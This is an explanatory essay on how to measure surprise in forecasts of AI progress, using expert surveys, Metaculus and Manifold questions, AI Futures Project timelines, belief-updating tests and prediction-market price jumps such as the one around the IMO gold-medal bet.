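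Taking the median of people's probabilities instead of the mean made a larger difference, by narrowing the forecast. The mean gives some weight to everyone who thinks the event may never happen, and for the automation of all occupations it does not reach 80% until 2843. Adamczewski preferred the median but had very little confidence that it was an improvement.

### Scoring dates before they arrive

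Lead times leave out how sure people were and ignore milestones that are still pending. Graders therefore choose a scoring date, work out the probability that forecasters gave to each milestone happening by then, and compare it with what happened. The usual formula is the Brier score:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. As with the log score, forecasters get the best expected Brier score by stating their true beliefs, but the Brier score penalizes extreme mistakes much less. If an event happens, a forecast of 2.3% scores 0.95 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.998, although their surprisals are 5.4 and 10 bits. The Brier score is therefore useful for measuring general accuracy, but not for measuring how shocked a very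 confident forecaster should be.

In February 2023, a grader judged that AI had achieved ten of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey, and estimated that respondents had expected about nine. The respondents' Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse if they had put every date 1.5 times further away (0.26) or 1.5 times nearer (0.29). This suggests that AI researchers in 2016 judged the overall pace of progress well.

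The score is less informative about whether the respondents knew which tasks would come first. When the grader randomly shuffled the dates among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so the respondents had some idea of the order. But giving all 32 tasks a 31% chance, the share that AI achieved, would also have scored 0.21. Nobody could have known that share in 2016, though giving every task a 28% chance, based on the respondents' own expectation that AI would achieve nine of them, would have scored almost as well.

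### Had AI done it?

The grader's first score was 0.19, which rose to 0.21 after an exchange with readers changed two verdicts. One was on the strategy game StarCraft, at which DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of human players but not the champions. The grader changed it from achieved to not achieved, but this didn't affect the score because respondents had forecast a 50% chance, which scores 0.25 either way. The grader also changed the verdict on whether AI could explain its moves in a game to achieved. Respondents had given that only a 10% chance, so this change accounted for the whole increase.

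A third verdict, on writing a high-school history essay that would get high marks, was also a close call. The grader marked this as not achieved, partly because a teacher had given two ChatGPT essays 9 out of 20 or lower. The grader later decided that AI could do it because of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and came out soon afterwards. Counting the essay as achieved would have raised the score to 0.24, so two of the 32 verdicts were enough to turn a respectable forecast into one barely better than answering 50% to everything.

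Transcription raised a similar problem. OpenAI's Whisper came close to professional transcribers on clear English, but the task specified a variety of accents and a noisy room. The blogger Scott Alexander graded both the 2016 and 2022 surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and he listed the task as achieved in 2022 for the first survey but as not yet achieved for the second.

The feasibility standard also makes forecasts hard to grade, because they are about what a lab could do if it chose to. In 2016, respondents were 90% sure that within six years AI would be able to beat the best human players of the mobile game Angry Birds. AI had not done so by 2023, perhaps because no leading lab had seriously tried. The respondents may have been right, but a grader who looks only at public achievements has to mark them wrong.

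### Six early, six late, then nine early

Alexander compared the 2016 survey's 50% dates with his own judgement of when AI did each task. Six tasks had arrived early and six were late, and he concluded that the experts had got the pace "just right". In his table, 11 of the 32 tasks had 50% dates up to 2023. Of these, five had arrived within about a year of the forecast and six hadn't arrived, including telephone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds and folding laundry.

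All six early tasks came from a different set of 15, whose 50% date was 2026. By 2023 a task in this set could be early but not late, so the six should be compared with the number that respondents' forecasts implied would be achieved by then. For most of these tasks, respondents had given a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within ten, which implies roughly 22% after six and a half years, or three or four of the 15. Six is somewhat more than that, and four of the six depended on language models. As in the Metaculus tournament, an overall result that looked accurate combined underestimates of progress in one area, here text and code, with overestimates in another.

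The 2022 survey took place in the summer, about three months before ChatGPT came out. Alexander found that AI had achieved nine of the survey's tasks earlier than the respondents' 50% dates, and none late or on time. But he was writing in 2023 and the earliest of those dates was 2024, so no task could have been late yet.

The respondents' ranges are much stronger evidence. Eight of the nine tasks arrived before the date by which respondents gave them a 10% chance of arriving. If the respondents had been calibrated, only about three of the 32 tasks should ever arrive that early.

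Some of the nine forecasts were strange because AI had done the tasks before the survey began. The 2022 respondents gave poker a 50% date of 2027, although a program called Pluribus had beaten professional players in 2019. Alexander dated two other tasks, sorting unfamiliar objects into groups and writing a simple sorting program in Python, to 2021, but the respondents said 2025. Grace had kept these tasks in the survey so that it would match the earlier one. Respondents may have assumed that a question about a task AI had already done must mean something harder.

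Alexander could test that excuse because, by his count, ChatGPT achieved five of the tasks, and none of those was a trick question when the respondents answered. The five included answering open-ended factual questions and explaining moves in a game. The respondents, who had published at the field's main conferences, had expected the five tasks to take about four, five, five, nine and ten years. Because one product did all five, this counts as a single large surprise for them.

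He suggests that respondents were describing how hard a problem seemed rather than forecasting a date. Forecasters joke that human-level AI is always about 30 years away, which they call Platt's law. If people say "six years" to mean that a problem seems hard but solvable, they will say it in 2016 and again in 2022. If the problem is then solved in 2022 or 2023, the 2016 answer will look prescient and the 2022 answer foolish. Between the two surveys, the median task's 50% date moved three years later, about halfway between not moving, as it would if respondents had a fixed date in mind, and moving six years, as it would if they always gave the same distance. The 2016 answers may therefore have been accurate partly by luck.

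### Thirteen years in one year

The best-known result from the series is a change in the forecast for when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date by which respondents gave this a 50% chance moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after moving only one year, from 2061, in the previous six years. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys, so the 13-year shift may reflect AI researchers' surprise, though it may not measure its size accurately.

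The change is real, since the questions were the same and adding four venues had no notable effect on the answers. Even the fixed-year group, which always gives later dates, put the event 34 years away in 2023, compared with a combined figure of 37 years in 2022. Respondents also moved up the date by which machines could do every *occupation*, from 2164 to 2116.

The large shift appears only in the 50% date for the vaguest question, which asked about machines that could do every task. The date by which respondents gave such machines a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027. Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 specific tasks in both years. The 50% dates for these moved one year earlier on average, though eleven moved later.

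When a forecast curve is flat, a small change in probability can move the date by many years. The averaged curve for 2023 puts the chance of reaching the milestone at 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. It rises by about two percentage points a year from 2031 to 2047 and by an average of half a point a year from then until 2110, so 13 years on this curve correspond to between 6 and 25 points. Respondents in 2022 gave a 50% chance by 2060, and those in 2023 gave roughly 56% to 75% by the same year. This is a substantial revision, but a much smaller one than a 13-year shift in one year suggests.

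Changes in question wording shift the forecast date by more than ChatGPT's release did. In 2023, the two ways of asking about dates produced answers 17 years apart. Respondents also expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues couldn't explain this 69-year gap. One possible cause is that only the question about occupations followed a series of questions about particular jobs, which might have made respondents think of obstacles.

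The wording is the same in every round, so it can't have caused the shift between 2022 and 2023. But because answers depend on wording, 2047 isn't a settled belief that ChatGPT could have overturned. Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of one, gives them equal weight and finds a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. A quarter of the experts gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. Yet only 10% of the people Grace and colleagues asked said they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the date.

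Papers that cite the survey's date for human-level machines usually give only the one for tasks, which is much earlier than the one for occupations. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 papers that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for human-level machines, of which six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both. Anyone who measures collective surprise from the dates in circulation is therefore mostly measuring changes in the date for tasks.

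### Mathematics

The respondents' worst misjudgements now seem to be about two mathematical tasks in the surveys. One is proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. The other, in the 2023 wording, is solving "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" such as a Millennium Prize problem. People other than the respondents also recorded forecasts for the Millennium problems.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
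|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents, 2016 | Theorems for top journals | 50% by 2066 |
| Survey respondents, 2022 | Theorems for top journals | 50% by 2037 |
| Survey respondents, 2023 | Theorems for top journals | 50% by 2045 |
| Survey respondents, 2023 | A long-standing unsolved problem | 50% by 2050 |
| Survey respondents, 2024 | A long-standing unsolved problem | 50% by about 2054 |
| Dan Mayland, expert panel co-author | A Millennium Prize problem, with the Clay Mathematics Institute's approval | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 |
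| Todd | A Millennium Prize problem | 7% by December 2027 |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | AI solves a Millennium Prize problem on its own | 50% by December 2035 |

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Respondents to the December 2024 survey had placed this event about 30 years ahead, but it took 21 months. By October, Todd reports, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

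The dates in the table can be slightly misleading. The theorem dates for 2016 and 2022 are medians of individual answers, while those for 2023 come from averaged curves, so the apparent delay from 2037 to 2045 may be an effect of the method. The same could be true of the move from 2050 to 2054, since AI Impacts had planned to adopt Adamczewski's code for later surveys. None of this makes the forecasts accurate. Even if the wording had shifted the 2023 date by 17 years, the full gap between the two framings of the question about human-level machines, the earlier date would still have been 2033.

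The 2023 respondents expected machines to outdo humans at every task three years before machines would solve a famous unsolved problem. These forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because humans hadn't solved those problems either, but they fit Alexander's suspicion that respondents were expressing how hard a task sounded. The forecasts for unsolved problems, 27 and 30 years, are close to the 30 years that Platt's law predicts.

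The 2016 respondents gave a 10% chance that AI could prove publishable theorems by 2026. If the results of 2026 count, the surprisal is only 3.3 bits, although the event arrived 40 years before the 50% date. The surprisal is low because the forecast was wide enough to leave room for an early arrival. Whether the results count is debatable, because the 2016 task also required AI to come up with the theorems, and many of the 2026 proofs settled questions that mathematicians had already posed.

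Todd's Millennium Prize forecast also scores very differently depending on what the question required. He calls his 7% "woefully off". If a solution only had to exist by the end of 2027, his surprisal is 3.8 bits and his Brier score on this question is 0.86, close to the worst possible. But if he was answering the expert panel's question, the Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year wait rules out a yes by that date, and the same 7% gives an excellent Brier score of 0.005. Mayland's 40% by 2030 is more informative than his 2% by 2027, because a proof from 2026 can still qualify by 2030.

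Todd's explanation of his mistake is more useful than either score. He had expected AI to take longer to saturate FrontierMath. He had also thought there might be a wide gap between solving problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict what happened. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

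## How forecasts are revised over time

Forecasts of distant events cannot yet be checked against outcomes, so only revisions to them can show surprise. For example, AI researchers moved their date for machines that can do every task from 2060 to 2047, while the event was still decades away. But forecasters should revise their forecasts when they learn something, so a researcher has to know how much revision ordinary learning would produce before calling any of it a shock.

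### Why a forecast should not drift

Suppose a forecaster gives an AI system a 30% chance of passing a medical exam this year and is waiting for a test report. A good report would raise her forecast to 50%, and a bad one would lower it to 20%. If she thinks a good report is half as likely as a bad one, the average of the forecasts she might hold tomorrow is (50 + 20 + 20) ÷ 3, or 30%, so her forecast is consistent. If she thinks the two reports are equally likely, the average is 35%, and she should say 35% today. In symbols:

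E[pₜ₊₁] = pₜ

Here pₜ is today's probability, pₜ₊₁ is tomorrow's, and E is the average over everything that might happen in between, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each possibility is. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. A forecaster who expects her probability to be higher next month, on average, has evidence that she isn't using yet.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, applied this rule to a habit he had noticed in others and in himself. When a company releases a better system, such as GPT-4, people who hadn't worried about AI causing a catastrophe become much more worried. That makes sense if the system is better than they expected. But anyone who could already predict that the next systems would impress and frighten them should have become more worried in advance.

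The rule limits how far people can expect their forecasts to move. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. If someone who gives a catastrophe a 1% chance were 60% sure that her forecast would one day reach 2%, her forecast should already be at least 0.6 × 2%, or 1.2%. One of Carlsmith's readers pointed out that repeated swings back and forth are suspicious too. A 20% forecast has at most a two-thirds chance of rising to 30%, and then at most a seven-eighths chance of falling back to 20%, so the chance of ten such round trips is below half a percent.

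Forecasters may be able to guess which way their forecasts will move next, even when the expected change is zero. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that the next AI system will be alarmingly clever. If it is, she will put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her forecast today should be 42%. She has an 80% chance of moving up by 8 percentage points and a 20% chance of moving down by 32, so her expected change is zero. Carlsmith thinks reasonable views about AI risk can follow this pattern, because when a danger depends on something likely but not certain, the risk estimate rises once that thing happens.

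He attributes much of the predictable worry to the difference between accepting a claim and feeling it. When he first heard about AI risk, at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and mentioned the film *I, Robot*. The argument later convinced him, but he still instinctively expected life to go on as normal. He repeats a comparison made by Katja Grace, who runs the survey of AI researchers, that the Second World War also seemed abstract in 1935. If he is right, a jump in forecasts after a product launch partly reflects how vivid the launch was, and overstates how much anyone learned from it.

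A run of revisions in one direction is weak evidence of a mistake. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson studied interest rate forecasts, which markets seem to revise predictably. When people are still learning about a process that changes slowly, their revisions can look predictable in hindsight even though each was reasonable at the time.

The rule applies to probabilities, but a median date can drift for good reason. Suppose an event always has a 10% chance of happening in the next year. The median wait is then about six and a half years, and it stays that long until the event happens. Each year without the event moves the median date one year later, and a sensible forecaster can predict this. An AI forecast whose date keeps moving earlier is therefore moving in the opposite direction from the drift that time alone would produce.

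### Movement against uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the rule into a test that researchers can run without knowing what the right forecast was. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the paper in 2021. The test compares two quantities. The first is movement, the sum of the squared changes in a forecast:

M = Σ (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²

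The second quantity is the reduction in uncertainty, where the uncertainty of a forecast p is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at a forecast of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a forecaster who follows the laws of probability, movement and the reduction in uncertainty are equal on average, however the news arrives. Once a question has resolved, no uncertainty remains, so the average movement should equal p(1 − p) calculated from the first forecast.

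If a forecast goes from p to q in one step, movement minus uncertainty reduction equals (2p − 1)(p − q). Since the average of q is p, this expression averages zero, and the same holds for every later step. Movement and uncertainty reduction are therefore equal on average. This also holds if KL divergence replaces the squared change and entropy replaces p(1 − p).

Augenblick and Rabin give the example of forecasting whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. The forecast starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to zero, a movement of 1/16 (the square of the change). If the first toss is heads, the forecast rises to 50%, and the second toss moves it to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

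Suppose a forecaster starts at 8%, goes to 50% after a startling result and then sees the event happen. Her movement is 0.42² + 0.50², or 0.43. Her uncertainty falls from 0.08 × 0.92, or 0.07, to zero. She moves almost six times as much as a rational forecaster would on average.

The forecaster may have done nothing wrong. Suppose the startling result had a 16% chance of appearing, and the event had a 50% chance of happening with that result and no chance without it. Then 8% was the right initial forecast. Her forecasts would have a total movement of 0.43 if the result appeared, whether or not the event followed, and less than 0.01 if the result did not appear. The expected movement is 0.07, as the rule requires, but about one path in six would move as much as hers.

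A single forecast would have to move far more to count as evidence of irrationality. For a question that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster's movement will exceed 2.69 at most 5% of the time, and their calculations suggest that the true limit is nearer 1.31. A forecast that went from 50% to 90%, down to 10% and back up to 90% would exceed 1.31. Rational movement has no corresponding lower limit. If an event depends on a politician getting through each day of a campaign without a blunder, a forecast can rise from 50% to certainty in steps so small that their squares add up to almost nothing.

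Many questions together are more informative than one. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is to use the standard version of the test only when total movement is at least 3. Reaching that total takes about 12 resolved questions if forecasts start at 50%, and about 41 if they start at 8%. These are minimums for the statistics to work, and detecting a modest bias takes much more data. If every question behaved like the 8% example, it would take about 440 unrelated questions before an excess of 20% was two standard errors from zero. The Metaculus tournament that Prieto analysed had 69 resolved questions, and many of them were related.

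Augenblick and Rabin studied more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by 20% on average. People who revised their forecasts a lot on one event tended to do so on others. In their models, forecasters move too much when they overreact to news or forget what they knew before, and too little when they underreact or cling to a first impression. Collective forecasts of AI could move too much or too little for the same reasons, and the average excess would show which tendency was stronger.

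The test mainly detects forecasts that keep returning towards 50%, so it misses some errors. For example, someone who moved every forecast from 50% to 75% regardless of the news would pass. High movement also doesn't always indicate poor updating. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found that questions with more movement had less accurate forecasts, with a correlation of 0.262, but hard questions could cause both.

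The test also doesn't work on a series of forecast dates. Movement between 1% and 99% is large because a probability must stay between 0 and 100%. Dates have no such limits, and Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could be normal for some process. A tester therefore needs to know the variance of the forecast, or has to track the probability that the event will happen by a fixed date.

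### When the odds triple

A cruder measure is whether a forecast crosses a set threshold. Tamay posed such a question on Metaculus, *Will AI progress surprise us by predictions of AGI jumping sharply?*, and Manifold's *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?* copied it for a play-money market. Both concern another Metaculus question, on whether machines will reach "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The test for parity is a two-hour exam in which three expert interviewers question a machine and three graduate students, one each from physics, mathematics and computer science.

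AI progress counts as surprising if the odds of parity at least triple within any two months, both in the crowd's forecast and in a separate forecast that Metaculus computes from the same predictions. The odds of an event with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p). At 60% the odds are 1.5, and tripling them gives 4.5, which corresponds to 81.8%. A forecast of 70% would have to reach 87.5%, and one of 90% would have to reach 96.4%.

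Odds are a sensible unit because new evidence multiplies them by the same factor wherever the forecast starts. Odds triple when forecasters see something they consider three times as likely to happen if parity is coming as if it isn't. Evidence of that strength moves a forecast from 60% to 81.8% or from 90% to 96.4%, although the second move is much smaller in percentage points.

The threshold has a flaw, which follows from Carlsmith's limit on doubling. Tripling the odds of a 60% forecast raises it to 81.8%, so a rational forecaster at 60% can think it up to 60 ÷ 81.8, or 73%, likely that her odds will one day triple. For a forecaster at probability p, the maximum is (1 + 2p) ÷ 3, which rises as she becomes more confident that the event will happen. In October 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave the jump an 80% chance, and traders on Manifold have priced it at 77%. Both groups were predicting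 a surprise, which can be rational.

By November 2025, the forecast on the underlying question, *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016), stood at 96%. From there, the odds triple when the forecast reaches 98.6%, a rise of less than three points that few people would call a sharp jump. The measure also ignores falls and misses gradual change. If the odds doubled every two months, a forecast would rise from 10% to 88% within a year without ever meeting the threshold.

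### Metaculus's date for general AI

Commentators probably quote the Metaculus series for Barnett (2020), *When will the first general AI system be devised*, more than any other as proof that AI has surprised people. The question is when someone will publicly announce a single system that meets four conditions. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the system must pass a two-hour test in which judges try to expose it as a machine, and it must be able to assemble a car from instructions. It must also show expert knowledge in many fields and do well on demanding intelligence tests.

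| When | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Mid-2057 | 35 |
| Spring 2023 | October 2031 | 8½ |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5 |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | 8 |
| February 2026 | 2033 | 7 |
| Late 2026 | April 2030 | 3½ |

In the year to spring 2023, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus moved about 26 years earlier. That trend did not continue. In February 2025, the median was 4 April 2030, with the middle half of the probability between October 2026 and April 2038. Within eight months, the median had moved to October 2033. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* records that by February 2026 the dates for a 25% and a 50% chance had both moved two years later over the previous year. After the AI Futures Project's announcement of 10 November 2026, which Metaculus listed among its key factors, the forecast was 15 April 2030, 11 days later than in February 2025.

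The movement test can be applied to forecasts for a fixed date. In February 2025, the forecasters gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving by April 2030. A year later, they gave 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033, which implies roughly 30% by April 2030. In late 2026, they were back at 50%. Their movement over the 21 months was about 0.08, while their uncertainty fell slightly and then returned to where it started. Although they revised twice without becoming more certain, a movement of 0.08 on one question is ordinary. The odds rose 2.3-fold over about nine months as the forecast returned to 50%, too little to trigger the tripling rule.

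The earlier revision was larger. Suppose that in spring 2022 the forecasters had given a 15% chance of general AI by October 2031. A year later they gave 50%, a movement of 0.12 that made the odds almost six times as high. Uncertainty rose from 0.13 to 0.25. Rational forecasters could still have revised this much after one very informative year, but the revision is hard to interpret because the forecasters of 2023 were often different people from those of 2022.

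On a second Metaculus question, about a weaker form of general AI, the median forecast moved from about 2050 in early 2020 to January 2026 in spring 2023, while the number of forecasters rose from about 20 to 747. Even if all of the original 20 were still included, newcomers supplied about 97% of the later forecasts, so the median could have fallen by decades without anyone changing their mind. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. A famous product launch could bring in many more of them.

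The crowd forecast, according to Metaculus, is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Under a rule that the site has used, the nth forecast, counting from the oldest, has a weight proportional to e^√n. With 1,900 forecasters, the newest 60 hold about half the total weight. This keeps the forecast from depending on people who answered in 2021 and forgot about it. But a few dozen excited people who visit in the week after a release can shift the forecast date by years, even though more than 1,800 others haven't looked at the question again.

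80,000 Hours criticizes the conditions as both too strict, since robots lag behind software, and too lenient, since they don't require a system to work independently for long periods or to have new scientific insights. A forecaster who became more pessimistic about robotics in 2025 would have moved the date later without expecting less of language models.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

Tracking named individuals avoids the problem of newcomers. The AI Futures Project has published its members' forecasts in unusual detail, including two long histories in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Some of the oldest entries are reconstructions. The 2070 median listed for Daniel Kokotajlo in 2018, for example, is a guess based on his Metaculus forecast of a 30% chance by 2040.

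| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
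| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland's date had moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, five in the same direction would happen one time in 16. He gave reasons for several of them. In 2021, he had been discounting the opinions of people in AI safety because he thought people who expect AI soon are the ones who join the field. In July 2022, after the forecasting contest on MATH and MMLU, he wrote that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated progress", and moved his median from 2060 to 2050. Later in 2025, both forecasters moved their dates later, Lifland partly because he had corrected his own model and partly because of evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down.

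*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, moved the forecasts the other way. The automated coder in the table is an AI system for which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. The forecasts changed partly because new models had kept METR's time horizons growing fast. Both forecasters now thought the horizons were doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. The change in his date therefore partly reflects a lower requirement, which the date alone doesn't show.

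In August, the dates moved earlier again, but the meaning of the forecasts had changed. Until then, the group hadn't settled whether its forecasts should allow for people slowing AI down, and its members had made different assumptions. From August, as Lifland and colleagues explain, all the forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who had allowed for a government slowdown in April would give an earlier date in August even with no new evidence. The group also replaced a model that relied only on time horizons with one that combined three methods, based on time horizons, company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers.

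The November revision was the most abrupt. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest of their models had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%, a surprisal of more than 4.6 bits. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate of progress anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one, so the true speed-up from AI may be smaller and the surprise milder.

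In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher, able to replace the best human ones, would exist before 2029. In November, he and his colleagues all thought it would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Since he thinks it will probably arrive a full year before his original deadline, it seems likely that his forecast for that deadline is now at least 75%, in which case his odds have at least tripled from 1:1. The superhuman researcher is a different and harder milestone than the automated coder, so the last two rows of the table can't be subtracted from each other.

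Newspapers have made a similar error in the opposite direction. When the group published a new model at the end of 2025, the Guardian and the Independent, among others, compared the year that *AI 2027* treated as most likely with the date the model gives when every input is set to its median. That date is neither a most likely year nor the forecasters' own median, so the difference between the two dates doesn't show how far anyone's forecast moved.

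### The same people and the same question

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked the same people the same question twice, in the summer of 2025 and between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The question was how much AI will have affected society by 2040, measured on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Each panellist assigned probabilities to the levels, from which their expected level can be calculated.

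Among the experts who answered both times, that expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Among superforecasters it rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved their gap with the experts. Among members of the public it hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century."

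New panellists cannot have caused these changes, and the wording stayed the same. A matched panel can still give misleading results if the people who drop out differ from those who stay, or if panellists come to understand a level differently, which could happen with a phrase as loose as a technology "of the century".

The averages also hide many individual revisions. Over the nine months, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Augenblick and Rabin's equality also holds for expected values if the variance replaces p(1 − p), so a rough check is possible. In the second round, experts on average put 35% on level 8, 24% on level 9 and 11% on level 10, which implies a variance of at least 1.2. With 26% of participants moving by more than one level, the average squared movement was at least 0.26. That is about a fifth of the total uncertainty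 about 2040, in a twentieth of the time.

Much of the individual movement was probably noise, though the months from mid-2025 to spring 2026 may have been that informative. Few people remember exactly how they spread their probabilities nine months earlier, and large random errors increase measured movement. This noise mostly cancels in an average, so the rises of 0.20 and 0.39 are better evidence of a shared change of opinion than any single panellist's revision.

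## Price jumps in prediction and financial markets

Unlike a panel that answers every few months, traders can react within minutes of an announcement, so an analyst can match a price change to a particular piece of news. Economists call this method an event study.

### From a price to a jump

Polymarket's market on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, works like most real-money prediction markets. Traders buy "yes" or "no" shares, and each share in the correct answer pays $1. A trader who thinks "yes" is 30% likely expects to make 8 cents on each 22-cent share, so she buys, which pushes the price up. The price settles where buyers and sellers balance, which is why people read 22 cents as a 22% chance.

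That reading is less reliable for distant events, because traders' money is locked up until the question settles. A trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere and gives an event a 50% chance should pay no more than 48 cents for a share that settles in a year. The problem is worse for very small probabilities. If "yes" costs 2 cents, a trader who is certain the answer will be no can buy "no" at 98 cents, but she will make only about 2% over the year, so she may well leave the price alone.

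To carry out an event study, the analyst fixes the moment when the news became public and takes the price shortly before and shortly after it. Both prices are then converted to log-odds, and the jump J is the difference:

L(p) = log₂( p ÷ (1 − p) )

J = L(p after) − L(p before)

Because it is a change in odds, J measures the strength of the news in bits whatever the starting price. A jump of 1 bit doubles the odds, and a jump of 3 bits multiplies them by eight. The analyst then compares the jump with ordinary movement:

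z = J ÷ (σ√k)

Here σ is the typical size of a daily change in log-odds, and k is the number of days between the two prices. A z of 1 is an ordinary change, while a z of 5 is hard to explain without the news.

### Eight per cent against sixteen

The best-documented market price on AI progress grew out of a November 2021 disagreement between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky about how soon an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Christiano first thought this was well over five years away. After looking up past problems and medal thresholds, he raised his estimate to 8% for the 2022 to 2025 contests, while Yudkowsky said at least 16%. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms of their bet.

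Yudkowsky and Christiano staked reputation rather than money on whether an AI system would win gold. Yudkowsky gave it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so a win would give Yudkowsky 1 bit of credit, while no win would give Christiano only about an eighth of a bit. One reader thought even 1 bit was too much, since neither man had spent long on the question, and Christiano largely agreed.

Christiano also wrote in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. The first change doubles the odds, which is an update of exactly 1 bit. Few people record beforehand how a piece of news would change their beliefs, and doing so makes it harder to exaggerate or understate their reaction later.

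### One market over three and a half years

Someone who had read the bet opened a play-money Manifold market on it, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. It would settle as yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI system had succeeded. In February 2022, a single trader pushed the price from 58% to 40%, roughly halving the odds without any news. Even 40% was far above the probability either man had given.

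In July 2024, an online article reported that Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal level, and the price rose by 20 percentage points. The article was soon retracted, but DeepMind then confirmed the result and the price rose by another 30 points. By early 2025, after OpenAI announced its o3 model, Manifold traders were buying at 81% to 85%, and Manifold listed the question at 79% around the same time. One trader called the change from a year earlier a "crazy vibeshift".

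The price then fell. In March 2025, researchers tested leading language models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs, and the models scored below 5%. Google's Gemini 2.5 scored about 25% soon afterwards. Later that year, before the international contest, the Manifold price was 45%. One forecaster recalled that the odds were about 50% a week before the announcement and then slid to about 26% because no company had said it was competing.

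OpenAI announced its gold-level score at about 1 a.m. on Saturday 19 July, and Google DeepMind followed on the Monday, according to Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. The Manifold price jumped to 93% after OpenAI's post. The market later settled as yes, with Christiano confirming it. The size of the jump depends on which earlier price the analyst uses:

| Price before | When | Jump to 93% (bits) | Surprisal of a "yes" (bits) |
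|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | February 2022 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| 79% | Early 2025 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 45% | Later in 2025, before the contest | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 26% | Days before the announcement | 5.2 | 1.9 |

An analyst who measured from early 2025 would conclude that traders had expected the gold, while one who measured from the final days would report that the odds rose 38-fold. If the fall from 50% to 26% was an ordinary week's movement, the log-odds typically changed by about 0.57 bits a day, and the final jump was about nine times as large.

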